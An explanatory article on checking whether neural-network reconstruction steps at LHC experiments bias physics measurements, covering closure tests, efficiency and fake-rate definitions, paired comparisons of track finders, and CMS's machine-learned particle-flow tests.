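# Checking that a machine-learned reconstruction step does not bias physics measurements

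## Reconstruction, simulation and the meaning of bias

Reconstruction is the stage of a particle physics experiment that turns recorded detector signals into particles, each with a type, position, direction and energy. Physicists traditionally wrote the rules for this stage by hand or fitted physical models to the signals, but they increasingly train neural networks to do parts of it. Such a learned step can be faster or more accurate than the conventional algorithm it replaces. It can also shift the measured value of the quantity the experiment is studying, and the shift may be hard to notice.

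### From hits to a measured quantity

At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), for example, the proton collider at CERN near Geneva, bunches of protons cross inside the detectors. In current running, one crossing typically produces more than 60 collisions, of which usually only one is of interest. The new particles fly outwards through layers of instruments. In ATLAS, one of the LHC's two large general-purpose detectors, the innermost layers are silicon pixels with about 86 million channels. A channel registers a hit when its charge passes a set threshold. Software groups neighbouring hits into a cluster, which marks where a particle crossed the sensor, to about 10 micrometres in the more precise direction.

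Track finding then joins these points into paths. *Track and Vertex Reconstruction with the ATLAS Inner Detector* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) describes the procedure. Three points in different layers form a seed, a rough first guess at a path. A Kalman filter, which updates the predicted path after each new point, extends the seed through the other layers. Many candidates use the same clusters, so another algorithm ranks them and discards the weaker ones. A final fit determines the position, direction and momentum of each remaining candidate, calculating the momentum from the curvature of the path in a magnetic field.

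The calorimeters surround the tracker. They are dense instruments that absorb most particles and measure their energy, and software groups their signals into clusters too. CMS, the other general-purpose detector, combines tracker and calorimeter information with a method called particle flow. Under its rules, an energy cluster in the inner calorimeter with no track pointing at it is a photon. A track with matching signals in the outer muon chambers is a muon. A track that fits neither an electron nor a muon is a charged hadron (a particle made of quarks), and energy in the outer calorimeter that no track accounts for is a neutral hadron.

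Each quark or gluon produces a jet, a narrow spray of particles, and the software groups these particles and adds up their momentum. An analyst can then select and count the events that contain, say, two muons or two jets of the right kind. The CMS trigger, which selects the events to keep in real time, discards most collisions before this point. Its hardware stage passes about 100,000 events a second to a farm of processors, which stores about 5,000 of them. The processors run a fast version of the same reconstruction, so if they miss a particle, the experiment can lose the whole event.

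### Where learned steps sit today

Some algorithms considered conventional contain neural networks. In ATLAS tracking, one network classifies each ambiguous pixel cluster as the product of one, two, or at least three particles, and others estimate where those particles crossed the sensor. Radiation slowly damages the pixels and reduces the charge they collect, so ATLAS retrains the networks on simulation that includes the damage. With retraining, the position resolution for conditions at the end of 2025 is 25% worse than in the undamaged detector; without it, the resolution would be about 45% worse.

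Flavour tagging, a later step in the chain, sorts jets by the kind of quark or particle that started them. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) presented GN2, a transformer (the architecture behind large language models) that uses a jet's tracks to estimate the probability that the jet contains a hadron with a bottom quark. ATLAS now uses GN2 as its tagger for data from the LHC's current run (ATLAS Collaboration, *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events*, 2026).

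In *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, Giacalone (2026) reviews a year of public results from the four main LHC experiments (ATLAS, CMS, ALICE and LHCb).

| Learned step | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ALICE looper generator | Simulates low-energy electrons that spiral in the detector | In production |
| CMS AXOL1TL and CICADA; ATLAS GELATO | Flag unusual collisions for the trigger | Running, GELATO at reduced rates |
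| LHCb jet-energy correction and flavour tagger | Correct jet energies, identify bottom and charm jets | Applied in a Higgs boson search on 2016 data |
| ALICE neural cluster finder | Discards clusters unlikely to belong to a track, refines the rest | Tested in commissioning runs |
| CMS machine-learned particle flow | Predicts all the particles of an event in one pass | Research |
| ATLAS GN3 | Successor to GN2 | Research |
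| ATLAS MaskFormer | Finds tracks in crowded jets | Research |
| LHCb GarNet | Identifies particles in a future calorimeter | Research |
| CMS Phase-2 jet tagger | Selects jets in the upgraded trigger | Research |

The networks in routine use mostly replace single components. The CMS particle-flow model is broader in scope, but it still starts from conventional tracks and calorimeter clusters (CMS Collaboration, 2026, *Full event interpretation with machine-learning-based particle-flow reconstruction in the CMS detector*). ALICE's generator is unusual because the learned model supplies part of the simulation, so an error in it could pass into the training examples for other networks.

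The number of simulated examples used for training is also growing. ATLAS trained its 12-million-parameter tagger on 417 million jets. A test version with 86 million parameters was trained on 7.7 billion jets, and at some settings it rejected charm jets up to 1.8 times better.

### Why the training examples are simulated

Training a network to reconstruct particles requires examples with known answers. These come from simulation, because nobody knows exactly which particles passed through the detector in a real collision. Physicists call the known answer in a simulated collision the truth. One program generates the outgoing particles from theory. Another, usually the Geant4 toolkit, simulates each particle's passage through a model of the detector, layer by layer, and produces the signals that the electronics would have recorded. The software also records which particle caused which signal.

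That note makes it possible to grade a reconstruction. ATLAS compares each reconstructed track with the true particles by calculating the share of the track's measurements that came from a given particle. Pixel measurements have a weight of ten, silicon strip measurements five, and measurements from the outermost straw tubes one. A track counts as matched if the weighted share is at least half, and as a fake otherwise.

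Efficiency is the fraction of true particles that the reconstruction finds, so interpreting it requires knowing which particles were counted. For the looser of two standard ATLAS track selections, it is about 85% in the central part of the detector. Much of the loss has little to do with the software, because many hadrons strike a nucleus in the detector material before they cross enough layers to leave a usable track. The efficiency is much higher if one counts only particles that left at least eight silicon measurements.

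The fake rate is the fraction of reconstructed particles that match no true particle, and reducing it usually lowers efficiency. ATLAS estimates that, with around 60 simultaneous collisions, 6.5% of the tracks in the looser selection are wrong combinations of measurements. The tighter selection reduces this to 0.16% but lowers efficiency by 5–10%.

Resolution and bias describe how well the reconstruction measures what it has found. For a fixed true value, resolution is the spread of the reconstructed values around their average, and bias is that average minus the true value. CMS jets of 100 GeV (a unit of energy) have a resolution of about 10%. An algorithm that returns values from 90 to 110 GeV for a 100 GeV jet, with an average of 100 GeV, has no bias despite its sizeable spread. If it returned 97 GeV every time, it would have perfect resolution but a bias of −3 GeV.

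Gambhir, Nachman and Thaler (2022), in *Bias and Priors in Machine Learning Calibrations for High Energy Physics*, put this formally. Write z for the true value, x for the recorded signals and f(x) for the reconstructed value. The detector response is p(x | z), the probability of each possible set of signals given what really passed through. The bias at z is then

b(z) = average of [f(x) − z], taken over the signals x that a particle with true value z produces.

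Bias is thus a function of z, so an algorithm can be right on average over a whole sample but too high at one end of the range and too low at the other. Physicists look for such errors with a closure test, in which they run the full procedure on simulation and check whether it recovers the known true value.

"Bias" also means the difference between the measured and true values of a physical quantity, such as a production rate. A bias in reconstruction does not necessarily bias the final measurement. If an analyst knows that reconstructed jet energies are 3% low and corrects for it, the result is unaffected.

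### The counting formula

Many collider measurements are at bottom a count. The cross section of a process expresses how readily it happens, in units of area, and the luminosity measures how many opportunities the accelerator provided. Then

cross section = (observed events − background) / (efficiency × luminosity).

Background means events of other kinds that pass the same selection. Efficiency is the fraction of wanted events that pass it, and is the term that depends most directly on the reconstruction.

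Suppose 1,000 wanted events took place and the selection kept 880 of them, so the real efficiency is 0.88. If the simulated efficiency is 0.90, the analyst divides 880 by 0.90 and concludes that there were 978 events, which is 2.2% too few. With a million times as many events, the answer would still be 2.2% low, but it would look very precise because the statistical uncertainty, the part that shrinks as events accumulate, would be tiny. The systematic uncertainty, which comes from imperfect knowledge of the detector, the simulation or the method, is supposed to cover this sort of mistake.

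In *Measurements of the inclusive W and Z boson production cross sections*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) applied the formula to decays of Z bosons, heavy particles that carry the weak force, into two muons. The result was 2.021 nanobarns, with a systematic uncertainty of 0.009, a luminosity uncertainty of 0.028 and a negligible statistical uncertainty. A 2.2% shift in this result would be 0.045 nanobarns, five times the systematic uncertainty. Because both muons must be found, a 2.2% error in the efficiency for a single muon would enter twice and lower the result by 4.4%. CMS corrects the simulated efficiencies with scale factors, the ratios of efficiency in data to efficiency in simulation.

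Fakes add to the background, which analysts predict and subtract from the observed count. If an analyst observes 1,000 events and subtracts a predicted background of 80 when the real background is 100, the count of wanted events is 920 instead of 900, which is 2.2% too high.

### A mediocre network can be safe and an excellent one unsafe

The efficiency in the formula has to be accurate, but it does not have to be high. For example, two networks might each process the same 10,000 real events. A mediocre network keeps 60% of them, and its simulated efficiency is also 60%. The analyst counts about 6,000 events, divides by 0.60 and recovers 10,000, with a statistical uncertainty of 1.3%. A much better network keeps 90%, but its simulated efficiency is 95%. The analyst then counts about 9,000 events and divides by 0.95, so the result is 5.3% too low, even though the statistical uncertainty has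 fallen to about 1.1%.

Nachman (2019), in *A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches*, made a general distinction between suboptimal and biased analyses. Too few training examples or too little training reduces the precision of an analysis, but the result can still be accurate if the simulation correctly describes the distribution of the network's output. If the simulation is wrong, even a well-trained network gives a biased result. Once trained, the network is a fixed function, like the formula for the mass of a jet, and in Nachman's words it "has no uncertainty in its accuracy" apart from what comes in through its inputs.

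This is a useful answer to the common worry that nobody knows the uncertainty "on the network", but only when the analyst uses the output to select or sort events and works out separately how often the selection succeeds. If the analyst instead takes the output at face value, for example by using a predicted jet energy as the jet's actual energy, the network's errors go straight into the result. Nachman allows for a similar exception in searches, where some shortcut formulas for statistical significance are valid only if the network has learned the ideal function exactly.

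### What changes when a model has many inputs

Reconstruction with hand-written rules also depends on simulation. The largest uncertainty on the simulated ATLAS tracking efficiency comes from the amount of material in the tracker, which determines how many hadrons are lost as they pass through it. ATLAS estimates this uncertainty by varying the simulated material by 5% overall, 10% in the innermost pixel layer and 25% in a region of cables and services. CMS derives the basic corrections to its conventional jet energies from simulation.

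A network changes how many things the simulation has to get right at once. *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) compared several networks that pick out jets from top quarks. The baseline network takes 15 summary quantities that physicists designed for the purpose. The others take the individual particles in the jet, described by around 200 numbers on average. A physicist can plot 15 quantities in data and simulation and investigate each disagreement. Plotting 200 is still possible, but the network's strength lies in how the numbers vary together, which plots of one quantity at a time do not show. A complete table of how the uncertainties on the inputs vary in pairs has 120 distinct entries for 15 inputs and 20,100 for 200. Nachman called the full table often unknown and impractically large, and considered this problem the biggest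 single obstacle to using so many inputs.

In the ATLAS comparison, the stronger networks tended to have larger uncertainties. With the selection set to keep half of the top-quark jets, the best network let through one ordinary jet in 156, compared with one in 47 for the baseline, but it was also among the most sensitive to changes in the simulation. The uncertainty estimates were approximate by design, and one network had both weak performance and large uncertainties.

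Using more inputs makes a simulation error harder to find beforehand, but GN2 is some evidence that it does not make a large error inevitable. ATLAS found that simulated and measured performance agreed about as well for GN2 as for its less powerful predecessor. The collaboration measured the tagger's performance directly in real collisions because it judged that correcting every mismodelled input variable was impractical.

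### Three routes to bias

An error can reach a published measurement through the training sample, through the simulated detector, or through an efficiency that varies with the quantity being measured.

The training sample matters because many different true values can produce the same signals. Gambhir and colleagues show that a network trained to minimise the average squared error, the most common method, learns the average true value of the training examples that share a given set of signals. If low-energy jets were far more common than high-energy ones in training, the network's estimate for a jet whose signals fit either is shifted towards the lower energy. This dependence on how common each true value was in the training sample, called prior dependence, remains even if the detector simulation is perfect.

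The simulated detector matters because training and correction both assume that p(x | z) is the same in simulation and in reality. But the real detector changes over time. Radiation has now reduced the charge collected in the innermost ATLAS pixel layer by nearly 60%, so a network trained on a simulation of the undamaged detector would learn the wrong signal for particles in that layer. The assumption can also fail less visibly, if the detector's response also depends on another property of the event that the simulation gets wrong.

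An efficiency that varies with the measured quantity can distort a result even when the average efficiency is known exactly. The standard ATLAS track finder, for example, becomes inefficient for particles produced more than about 5 mm from the beam line. A simplified version of such an algorithm, used to measure how far an unstable particle travels before it decays, would find every decay within 5 mm and none beyond. If the true average distance is 5 mm, it would find 63% of the decays. An analyst who knows that figure can get the right total from the counting formula, but the average distance among the decays found would be 2.1 mm, less than half the true value.

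To correct for an efficiency that varies with a particle's production distance from the beam line, the analyst needs to know the efficiency at each distance. No correction is possible where the algorithm finds no particles. ATLAS runs a second tracking pass for particles produced far from the beam line, with useful efficiency out to about 300 mm. The conventional algorithm explicitly requires a seed to point to within 5 mm of the beam line. A network trained mostly on particles produced close to the beam could acquire a similar limit that does not appear in its code.

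## Comparing a learned track finder with the conventional one in simulation

Developers of a learned step usually begin by running it and the conventional algorithm on the same simulated collisions, where the true particles are known, and checking both results against them. Physicists have done this most thoroughly for track finding. The comparison typically yields two efficiencies, such as 96.0% and 96.5%. Each efficiency depends on what counts as a found track and which particles count as findable, and is hard to interpret without the number of false tracks the algorithm also produced.

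### Two ways to join the points

The conventional track finder at ATLAS and CMS is a combinatorial Kalman filter, which extends a seed of three points layer by layer. If several measurements lie close to where it predicts the track will cross the next layer, it follows each as a separate branch and later drops branches that fit badly or skip too many layers.

Conventional track finding is accurate but slow in crowded events. The computation it requires grows with the second or third power of the number of hits, according to *Graph Neural Network-Based Track Finding in the LHCb Vertex Detector* (Correia, Giasemis and colleagues, 2024). An upgrade of the LHC, due to start taking data in 2030, will raise the number of simultaneous collisions to about 200.

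A graph neural network considers all the hits together. Each hit is a node in a graph, and each possible connection between two hits is an edge. Vallier (2025), in *ATLAS ITk GNN Track Reconstruction Chain*, describes the version that ATLAS is developing for its upgraded tracker:

1. **Graph construction.** An event has about 300,000 points, so connecting every pair would create tens of billions of edges. ATLAS keeps only plausible ones. It uses either a lookup table of connections that occurred in 90,000 simulated events, or a small network that places hits from the same particle close together in an abstract space.
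2. **Edge scoring.** The main network passes information between connected hits eight times and then gives each edge a score from 0 to 1.
3. **Track building.** The software deletes edges with low scores. The chains of hits that remain are the track candidates.
4. **Fitting.** The conventional final fit follows unchanged.

If graph construction leaves out a true edge, later steps cannot restore it. Simulation therefore influences the result through both the edges included in the graph and their scores.

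### What counts as a found track

Like ATLAS, most groups match a track to a true particle by the share of the track's hits that the particle caused, but the minimum share varies. *Physics and Computing Performance of the EggNet Tracking Pipeline* (Chan, Wang and Calafiura, 2025) requires more than 50%. LHCb requires 70%, according to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (Giasemis, 2025). *Noise Filtering Algorithm Based on Graph Neural Network for STCF Drift Chamber* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) requires 80% for a gas-filled tracker at a proposed Chinese collider.

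The choice can matter more than the algorithm. Suppose there are 10,000 findable particles and an algorithm returns 9,700 tracks, no two of them for the same particle. In 9,300 of the tracks, at least 80% of the hits come from one particle. The share is 70–80% in another 200, 50–70% in 150, and below 50% in the last 50. The same 9,700 tracks then give three different results:

| Minimum share of hits | Efficiency | Fake rate |
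|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.5% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 95.0% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 93.0% | 4.1% |

The denominator of the efficiency, meaning the particles that the algorithm should find, also varies. LHCb counts a particle if it left at least three hits in the vertex detector. *Curvature-Aware Edge Dynamic GNNs for Low-$p_T$ Track Reconstruction at HL-LHC* (2026) requires five hits and sets other conditions, such as an origin near the main collision point.

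Many studies also set a threshold on transverse momentum, the part of the momentum at right angles to the beam. If an algorithm finds 85% of 4,000 particles between 0.5 and 1 GeV and 97% of 6,000 particles above 1 GeV, its efficiency is 92.2% with a 0.5 GeV threshold and 97% with a 1 GeV threshold.

This makes it risky to compare efficiencies across papers. *Track and Vertex Reconstruction with the ATLAS Inner Detector* gives an average efficiency of just over 75% for particles above 500 MeV under the strictest standard selection. EggNet, the graph network that Chan and colleagues tested, found about 96% of particles. But the ATLAS figure counts particles lost in the detector material as missed, and it comes from a selection strict enough to keep fakes below 0.2%. The two figures are also for different detectors, so comparing them doesn't show which algorithm is better.

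If an algorithm splits one particle's path into two tracks, both can pass the matching test, so the comparison needs a rule for duplicates. Chan and colleagues count the particle as found once and report the duplicate rate separately. *Curvature-Aware Edge Dynamic GNNs for Low-$p_T$ Track Reconstruction at HL-LHC* allows each true track only one match, the one with the best overlap. Both rules keep duplicates from inflating the efficiency, but an analyst who counts tracks in a jet would still count the particle twice.

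Definitions of the fake rate differ too. Most studies use the fraction of tracks that match no particle, but Jia and colleagues use the fraction of events with at least one such track. Their graph network, which removes noise hits before a conventional track finder runs, reduced this per-event rate from 8.7% to 1.7% in simulated events with only two charged pions each. In LHC events with 1,000 tracks each, a fake rate of 0.1% per track would put at least one fake in about 63% of events.

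A track can also match a particle while missing most of its hits. If a particle leaves twelve hits and the algorithm picks up only three of them, the particle still counts as found because all the track's hits are correct. LHCb therefore also reports hit efficiency, the fraction of the particle's hits that the track includes.

This helped Giasemis diagnose a problem in an early version of LHCb's graph network. The network found only 78% of electrons that crossed the whole tracking system. When the developers reduced the minimum length of a track from three hits to two, the figure rose to 98%, but hit efficiency for these electrons fell from 90% to about 84% and the duplicate rate doubled. The underlying problem was that the network merged tracks that shared hits. About 55% of electrons share hits with another particle, mostly because electrons and positrons emerge in pairs from the detector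 material and start along the same path. The developers fixed this by having the network score pairs of adjoining edges (triplets of hits) as well as single edges.

### Equal fake rates and narrow slices

With a graph network, a developer can raise the efficiency by lowering the score an edge needs to survive, but this lets through more false connections as well as more true ones. For a fair comparison, the developer should either adjust the thresholds until both algorithms have the same fake rate and then compare efficiencies, or plot efficiency against fake rate for each over a range of thresholds.

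*Deployment of a Graph-Based Track Seeder for the ATLAS Phase-II Tracking Upgrade* (2026) reports that the new ATLAS seeding algorithm has a higher efficiency than the existing one for particles within about 15 degrees of the beam, but also a higher fake rate there. From these two results alone, we cannot tell whether the new seeder is better at distinguishing real tracks from false ones or just accepts more of both.

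A single score that combines efficiency and fake rate can hide differences that matter to an analysis. *Curvature-Aware Edge Dynamic GNNs for Low-$p_T$ Track Reconstruction at HL-LHC* multiplies the efficiency by one minus the fake rate. By this formula, 96% efficiency with 5% fakes scores 0.912, and 93% efficiency with 2% fakes scores 0.911. A search for a rare decay with many tracks might need the higher efficiency, while a search in which fakes could imitate the signal might need the lower fake rate.

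Equal fake rates over the whole sample are also not enough, because the rates can still differ at particular momenta. *mkFit for track fitting with the CMS Phase-2 detector* (2026) compares two conventional ways of fitting the same CMS tracks. At low transverse momentum, the newer fit has a fake rate up to 1.5 times higher, but still below 4%. Above 10 GeV, its fake rate is lower by almost a factor of two. Low-momentum tracks are far more common, so the overall rate would mostly reflect the increase and could hide the improvement at high momentum.

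Average efficiency can also hide differences between particles. *Double Metric Learning for Building Directed Graphs with Chain Connections* (Chan, 2026) compares two networks for the graph-construction step of the ATLAS pipeline. The developers tuned both to keep nearly all the true edges, and the simpler network keeps 99.81% of them while the newer one keeps 99.72%. But the newer network keeps significantly more of the edges that belong to high-momentum particles, and its graph is about 5% smaller. Someone who looked only at the average could pick the wrong network for a search that depends on high-momentum particles.

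Four variables are particularly useful for slicing:

- **Momentum.** Slow particles scatter more in the material, and fast ones are rare in many training samples.
- **Angle.** The direction of a particle determines which layers it crosses and how much material it meets.
- **Particle density.** Neighbouring tracks compete for hits, especially inside jets.
- **Displacement from the collision point.** A network can acquire a hidden limit here from its training sample, as noted earlier.

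The ATLAS network's training targets show why these slices are needed. The targets are particles above 1 GeV produced within 26 cm of the beam line, and Vallier notes that the developers had temporarily masked electrons. An average over such particles would not reveal problems with electrons or more displaced decays.

### Counting disagreements

Both algorithms process the same simulated particles, so most of their successes and failures coincide. Suppose that algorithm A finds 9,600 of 10,000 true tracks and algorithm B finds 9,650:

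| | B finds the track | B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A finds the track | 9,480 | 120 |
| A misses it | 170 | 230 |

The difference in efficiency comes entirely from the 290 tracks on which the algorithms disagree. It is (170 − 120) / 10,000 = 0.50%, and its statistical uncertainty is

√[170 + 120 − (170 − 120)² / 10,000] / 10,000 = 0.17%.

A common mistake is to treat the two efficiencies as if they came from independent samples. The uncertainty would then be

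√[(0.960 × 0.040 + 0.965 × 0.035) / 10,000] = 0.27%.

The difference is 2.9 times its uncertainty with the correct calculation, but only 1.9 times with the wrong one. The mistake makes it easier for someone checking a new algorithm to dismiss a real loss as chance, even though the larger uncertainty looks cautious.

Even the paired formula assumes that each track is an independent trial. Tracks in one event share the same crowded regions, so it is safer to resample whole events many times, keeping both algorithms' results for each event together, and measure how much the difference between them varies. Similarly, if a study enlarges its sample by rotating each simulated event ten times, the copies are not independent events.

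It is also useful to examine the individual tracks on which the two finders disagree. If the 120 tracks that only A finds have nothing in common, B is probably the better choice. But if 100 of them are among the 200 tracks with the highest momentum, B misses at least half of that group, despite its higher overall efficiency.

### Results on TrackML

Many papers that introduce new methods report results on TrackML, a public dataset made for a machine-learning competition. It simulates a generic tracker in the crowded conditions of the upgraded LHC. An event has on average about 9,000 particles and 108,000 points, roughly a third as many points as an event in the ATLAS simulation.

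Chan and colleagues trained EggNet on 2,000 TrackML events and tested it on 400. They compared training on whole events with training on slices of events, which takes about a tenth of the time and memory:

| Training | Efficiency | Duplicates | Fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole events | 95.87% | 2.76% | 0.19% |
| Slices of events | 96.38% | 4.28% | 0.21% |

The study describes the two versions as very similar. The test included about 467,000 particles, so the half-point gain in efficiency is much larger than chance would explain, even in an unpaired comparison, but the duplicate rate rose by half. Both versions were less efficient at high transverse momentum, probably because the training sample contained too few such particles. The study did not run a conventional algorithm for comparison. A further test is planned on the more realistic ATLAS simulation.

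TrackML is useful for testing whether a method can handle so many points, and because it is public, other groups can repeat the test. It is less useful for predicting efficiency in a particular experiment, because its generic detector lacks that experiment's quirks. The ATLAS pipeline, for example, needs two strip clusters to make one three-dimensional point. If the detector misses either cluster, the network never receives the point, whereas the conventional finder can still use the remaining cluster.

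### Results on full detector simulation

Vallier reports ATLAS tests on simulated top-quark events with 200 simultaneous collisions. The standard track selection, designed for the Kalman filter, requires at least nine clusters in the central region and allows at most two holes, which are layers where a measurement should exist but does not. Tracks from the graph network tend to have fewer clusters, so this selection puts them at a disadvantage. ATLAS therefore repeated the comparison with a relaxed selection for both algorithms, requiring at least seven clusters and allowing up to four holes.

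Vallier calls the network competitive with the conventional finder. It lost some efficiency at high transverse momentum, which Vallier attributes to the small number of such tracks in the 10,000 training events. The evidence on fakes is indirect: the number of reconstructed tracks rose linearly with the number of simultaneous collisions, even with the relaxed selection. Random combinations of hits should increase faster than that, so the linear rise suggests there are few fakes. This test would not detect a small fake rate that stayed constant.

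In July 2025 ATLAS had yet to study electrons, displaced particles or an imperfect detector. Later that year, *Optimizations of the ATLAS ITk GNN reconstruction pipeline* (2025) presented first studies of electrons and of stability against detector defects, along with improvements in efficiency, fake rate and resolution. It again described the physics performance as competitive.

LHCb provides a more detailed comparison. Its vertex detector surrounds the collision point and has no magnetic field, so tracks there are nearly straight. The conventional algorithm, Search by triplet, finds three hits in neighbouring modules and extends the line through them, allowing one plane without a hit. Correia and colleagues trained the graph network on 700,000 events from the full LHCb simulation, in which about 15% of the hits were noise left over from earlier collisions.

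The training sample excluded tracks that were too crooked, which made up 2.5% of findable tracks, but the test sample kept them. This is good practice, because if both samples had excluded them, the score would not have included any failures on these difficult tracks.

Giasemis gives the results by particle type. "Long" tracks continue into the detectors beyond LHCb's magnet, and strange decays produce particles some distance from the collision point.

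| | Conventional | Full network pipeline | Network without triplet step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, long tracks except electrons | 99.35% | 99.35% | 97.96% |
| Efficiency, long electrons | 95.21% | 98.10% | 51.82% |
| Efficiency, long tracks from strange decays | 97.53% | 97.43% | 92.23% |
| Efficiency, electrons seen only in the vertex detector | 67.84% | 83.60% | 49.93% |
| Efficiency, strange-decay tracks seen only in the vertex detector | 94.25% | 93.69% | 84.33% |
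| Fake rate | 2.18% | 1.01% | 2.07% |

The full pipeline is as efficient as the conventional one for ordinary long tracks and produces half the fakes, so it can be called better on those tracks without adjusting thresholds. It is also much better for electrons, but slightly worse for strange decays in both categories. Giasemis suggests this is because particles from strange decays travel at a steeper angle to the beam line and the graph-construction step leaves out some of their edges. The table doesn't include uncertainties, so the 0.10-point difference for long tracks may be chance.

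The last column shows results for the version of the network that Giasemis implemented for LHCb's trigger, which runs on graphics processors. This version leaves out the triplet step. Its fake rate is close to that of the conventional algorithm, and its efficiency for ordinary long tracks is only 1.4 points lower, but it loses nearly half of the long electrons. Results for ordinary tracks alone would not have revealed this loss, and neither would testing the full pipeline and then deploying the reduced one.

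### Precision and tails

The final fit can also be learned. In *Fast and Precise Learned Charged-Particle Trajectory Regression at the Large Hadron Collider*, Renusch, Huth and colleagues (2026) trained a network to replace the Kalman filter that normally does this. They used 381 million simulated muon tracks in the Open Data Detector, a public detector design with full simulation. Both methods received the same correctly assigned hits, so the comparison tested only the fitting.

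Renusch and colleagues measured the resolution of five quantities that describe a track, including its direction and its charge divided by its momentum. Analysts in the field usually measure resolution as the spread of the errors that remain after they discard any error more than three standard deviations from the average, recalculate, and repeat until nothing changes. Renusch and colleagues also reported the spread with every track included, which is more sensitive to occasional large errors.

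Across all the test samples, the network's central spread was between 2.3% smaller and 1.5% larger than the Kalman filter's. Its full spread, which includes the tails, was between 5% smaller and 1.8% larger. For the momentum of muons between 1 and 70 GeV, the network's central spread was 1.54% ± 0.07% larger, but its full spread was about 4% smaller. It was therefore slightly less precise for typical muons and better at avoiding large errors. The uncertainties come from 400 paired resamplings.

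This is strong evidence that a network can match Kalman precision for muons with correctly assigned hits. It is weaker evidence for performance in a working experiment, where some hits are assigned to the wrong particle and electrons radiate energy and change course. The published resolution curves also include only tracks that both methods fitted, so they exclude any track that either method failed to fit. In general, a smaller spread can be an artefact of prior dependence.

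The tails can matter far more than in the muon study. *Vertex reconstruction for a search for neutron—antineutron conversions with HIBEAM* (2026) compares four methods for a proposed experiment at the European Spallation Source in Sweden. A neutron that had turned into an antineutron would annihilate in a thin carbon foil, and the reconstruction must locate this point from the outgoing tracks. The position matters because the experiment expects almost no background, so a single convincing event could be a discovery.

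Two of the methods are conventional. One uses a Kalman filter, and the other, TrackLess, draws lines through pairs of hits and looks for the place on the foil where most of them meet. GraphNeT is a graph network, and IterGNN combines conventional clustering with two graph networks. All four normally reject events with only one track.

| Method | Median error | 90% of errors are below | Efficiency | 90% of errors are below, with single-track events kept |
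|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman | 6.1 mm | 107 mm | 79% | 110 mm |
| TrackLess | 4.6 mm | 12 mm | 68% | 25 mm |
| GraphNeT | 4.3 mm | 15 mm | 80% | 20 mm |
| IterGNN | 5.6 mm | 28 mm | 79% | 30 mm |

The medians are within 2 mm of each other, but the 90% limits differ by a factor of nine. A plot of typical errors would make the methods look almost the same. The average horizontal error would not show the difference either. It was below 0.2 mm for every method because large errors in opposite directions cancel.

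TrackLess has the shortest tail in the normal comparison, but it also rejects about ten percentage points more events than the others. When the study kept single-track events, all four efficiencies rose to 97% or 98% and GraphNeT had the shortest tail. Some of TrackLess's apparent advantage therefore came from rejecting difficult events.

The study then added up to eight background electrons to each event, far more than the experiment expects. With eight, the Kalman method's median error rose to 54 mm, but its efficiency rose from 79% to 94%. Efficiency here is the share of events for which the method returned an accepted vertex, however wrong, and the background tracks probably helped events pass the two-track minimum. GraphNeT's median error rose only to 7.0 mm, but it had an advantage because the researchers trained a separate model for each number of added electrons, which nobody would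 know in advance in real data. TrackLess, which needs no training, had a median error of 5.4 mm.

### Errors in the shared simulation

All these comparisons test both algorithms on the same simulated events, so they can measure the difference between the algorithms far more reliably than the efficiency of either one in a real detector.

If the simulated detector contains too little material, both efficiencies can come out too high. Suppose the simulation gives 96.0% for A and 96.5% for B, but both true efficiencies are two percentage points lower. B is still more efficient by half a point, but a cross section that depends on finding one such track would be 2.1% too low with either algorithm.

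The simulation can also favour the network. The training and test events normally come from the same program, so the network may learn details of the simulation that do not exist in the real detector and score better by using them. The Kalman filter also relies on assumptions about material and magnetic field, but it has much less freedom to pick up accidental patterns.

An algorithm's efficiency cannot reveal some errors in the simulation, because its denominator includes only particles that leave at least three hits. In the LHCb simulation, the vertex detector registers a hit about 99% of the time when a particle crosses a plane. A particle that crosses exactly three planes, with at most one hit in each, therefore leaves the three hits it needs to count as findable 97% of the time. If the real figure per plane were 97%, this would drop to 91%, and neither algorithm's efficiency would show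 the loss.

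## Running both algorithms on the same recorded collisions

Recorded collisions are free of simulation errors, but their correct reconstruction is unknown. Physicists can still run both algorithms on the same recorded events and look at where the results differ. CMS did this for MLPF, a neural network that replaces the particle-flow step, which combines tracks and calorimeter clusters into a list of particles. *Full event interpretation with machine-learning-based particle-flow reconstruction in the CMS detector* describes MLPF and its tests in simulation and data.

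CMS replaced only the particle-flow step in its reconstruction software, where a setting switches between the conventional algorithm and MLPF. Both algorithms receive the same tracks and clusters. The same software then removes particles from other simultaneous collisions, using a method called PUPPI, and groups the rest into jets. Any difference between the jets therefore comes from the particle-flow step.

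In an earlier version, the network also estimated whether each particle came from another collision, and this estimate replaced part of PUPPI (Mokhtar, 2025, *Machine-learning based particle-flow algorithm in CMS*). A difference in the jets could therefore have come from either the new reconstruction step or the change to PUPPI.

Keeping the other steps unchanged can put the new algorithm at a disadvantage, because developers tuned those steps for the old one. CMS had not yet retuned its dedicated electron and muon software for MLPF, so it postponed a detailed study of isolated electrons and muons.

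### What goes in and what comes out

Conventional particle flow extends each track to the calorimeters, links it to nearby clusters, and then applies its rules. Overlapping particles are difficult to reconstruct. If a 20 GeV track points at clusters with 30 GeV of energy, the extra 10 GeV could be a neutral hadron or a fluctuation in the calorimeter's response to the charged one. The conventional algorithm compares the excess with the energy expected from the charged hadron, while MLPF learns how to treat such cases from simulated examples.

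An event with a realistic number of simultaneous collisions has about 5,000 tracks and clusters. The network receives each track's momentum, direction, charge, number of hits and measurement uncertainties, and each cluster's energy, position, time, size and shape at different depths. It is a transformer with 5.1 million parameters. Its attention layers calculate how relevant each track or cluster is to every other one, so the interpretation of a cluster can depend on all the tracks around it.

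For each track or cluster, the network returns:

- a score for whether it represents a particle
- a score for each particle type
- the particle's direction
- the particle's momentum and energy, as corrections to the measured values.

The software keeps particles with a score above 0.5 and gives each one the type with the highest score.

### Defining the right answer

CMS trained the network on simulated events. The training target for each event is the list of generated particles that left hits in the detector, either directly or through their decay products. CMS did not use the full list of generated particles because some of them miss the detector or leave no signal.

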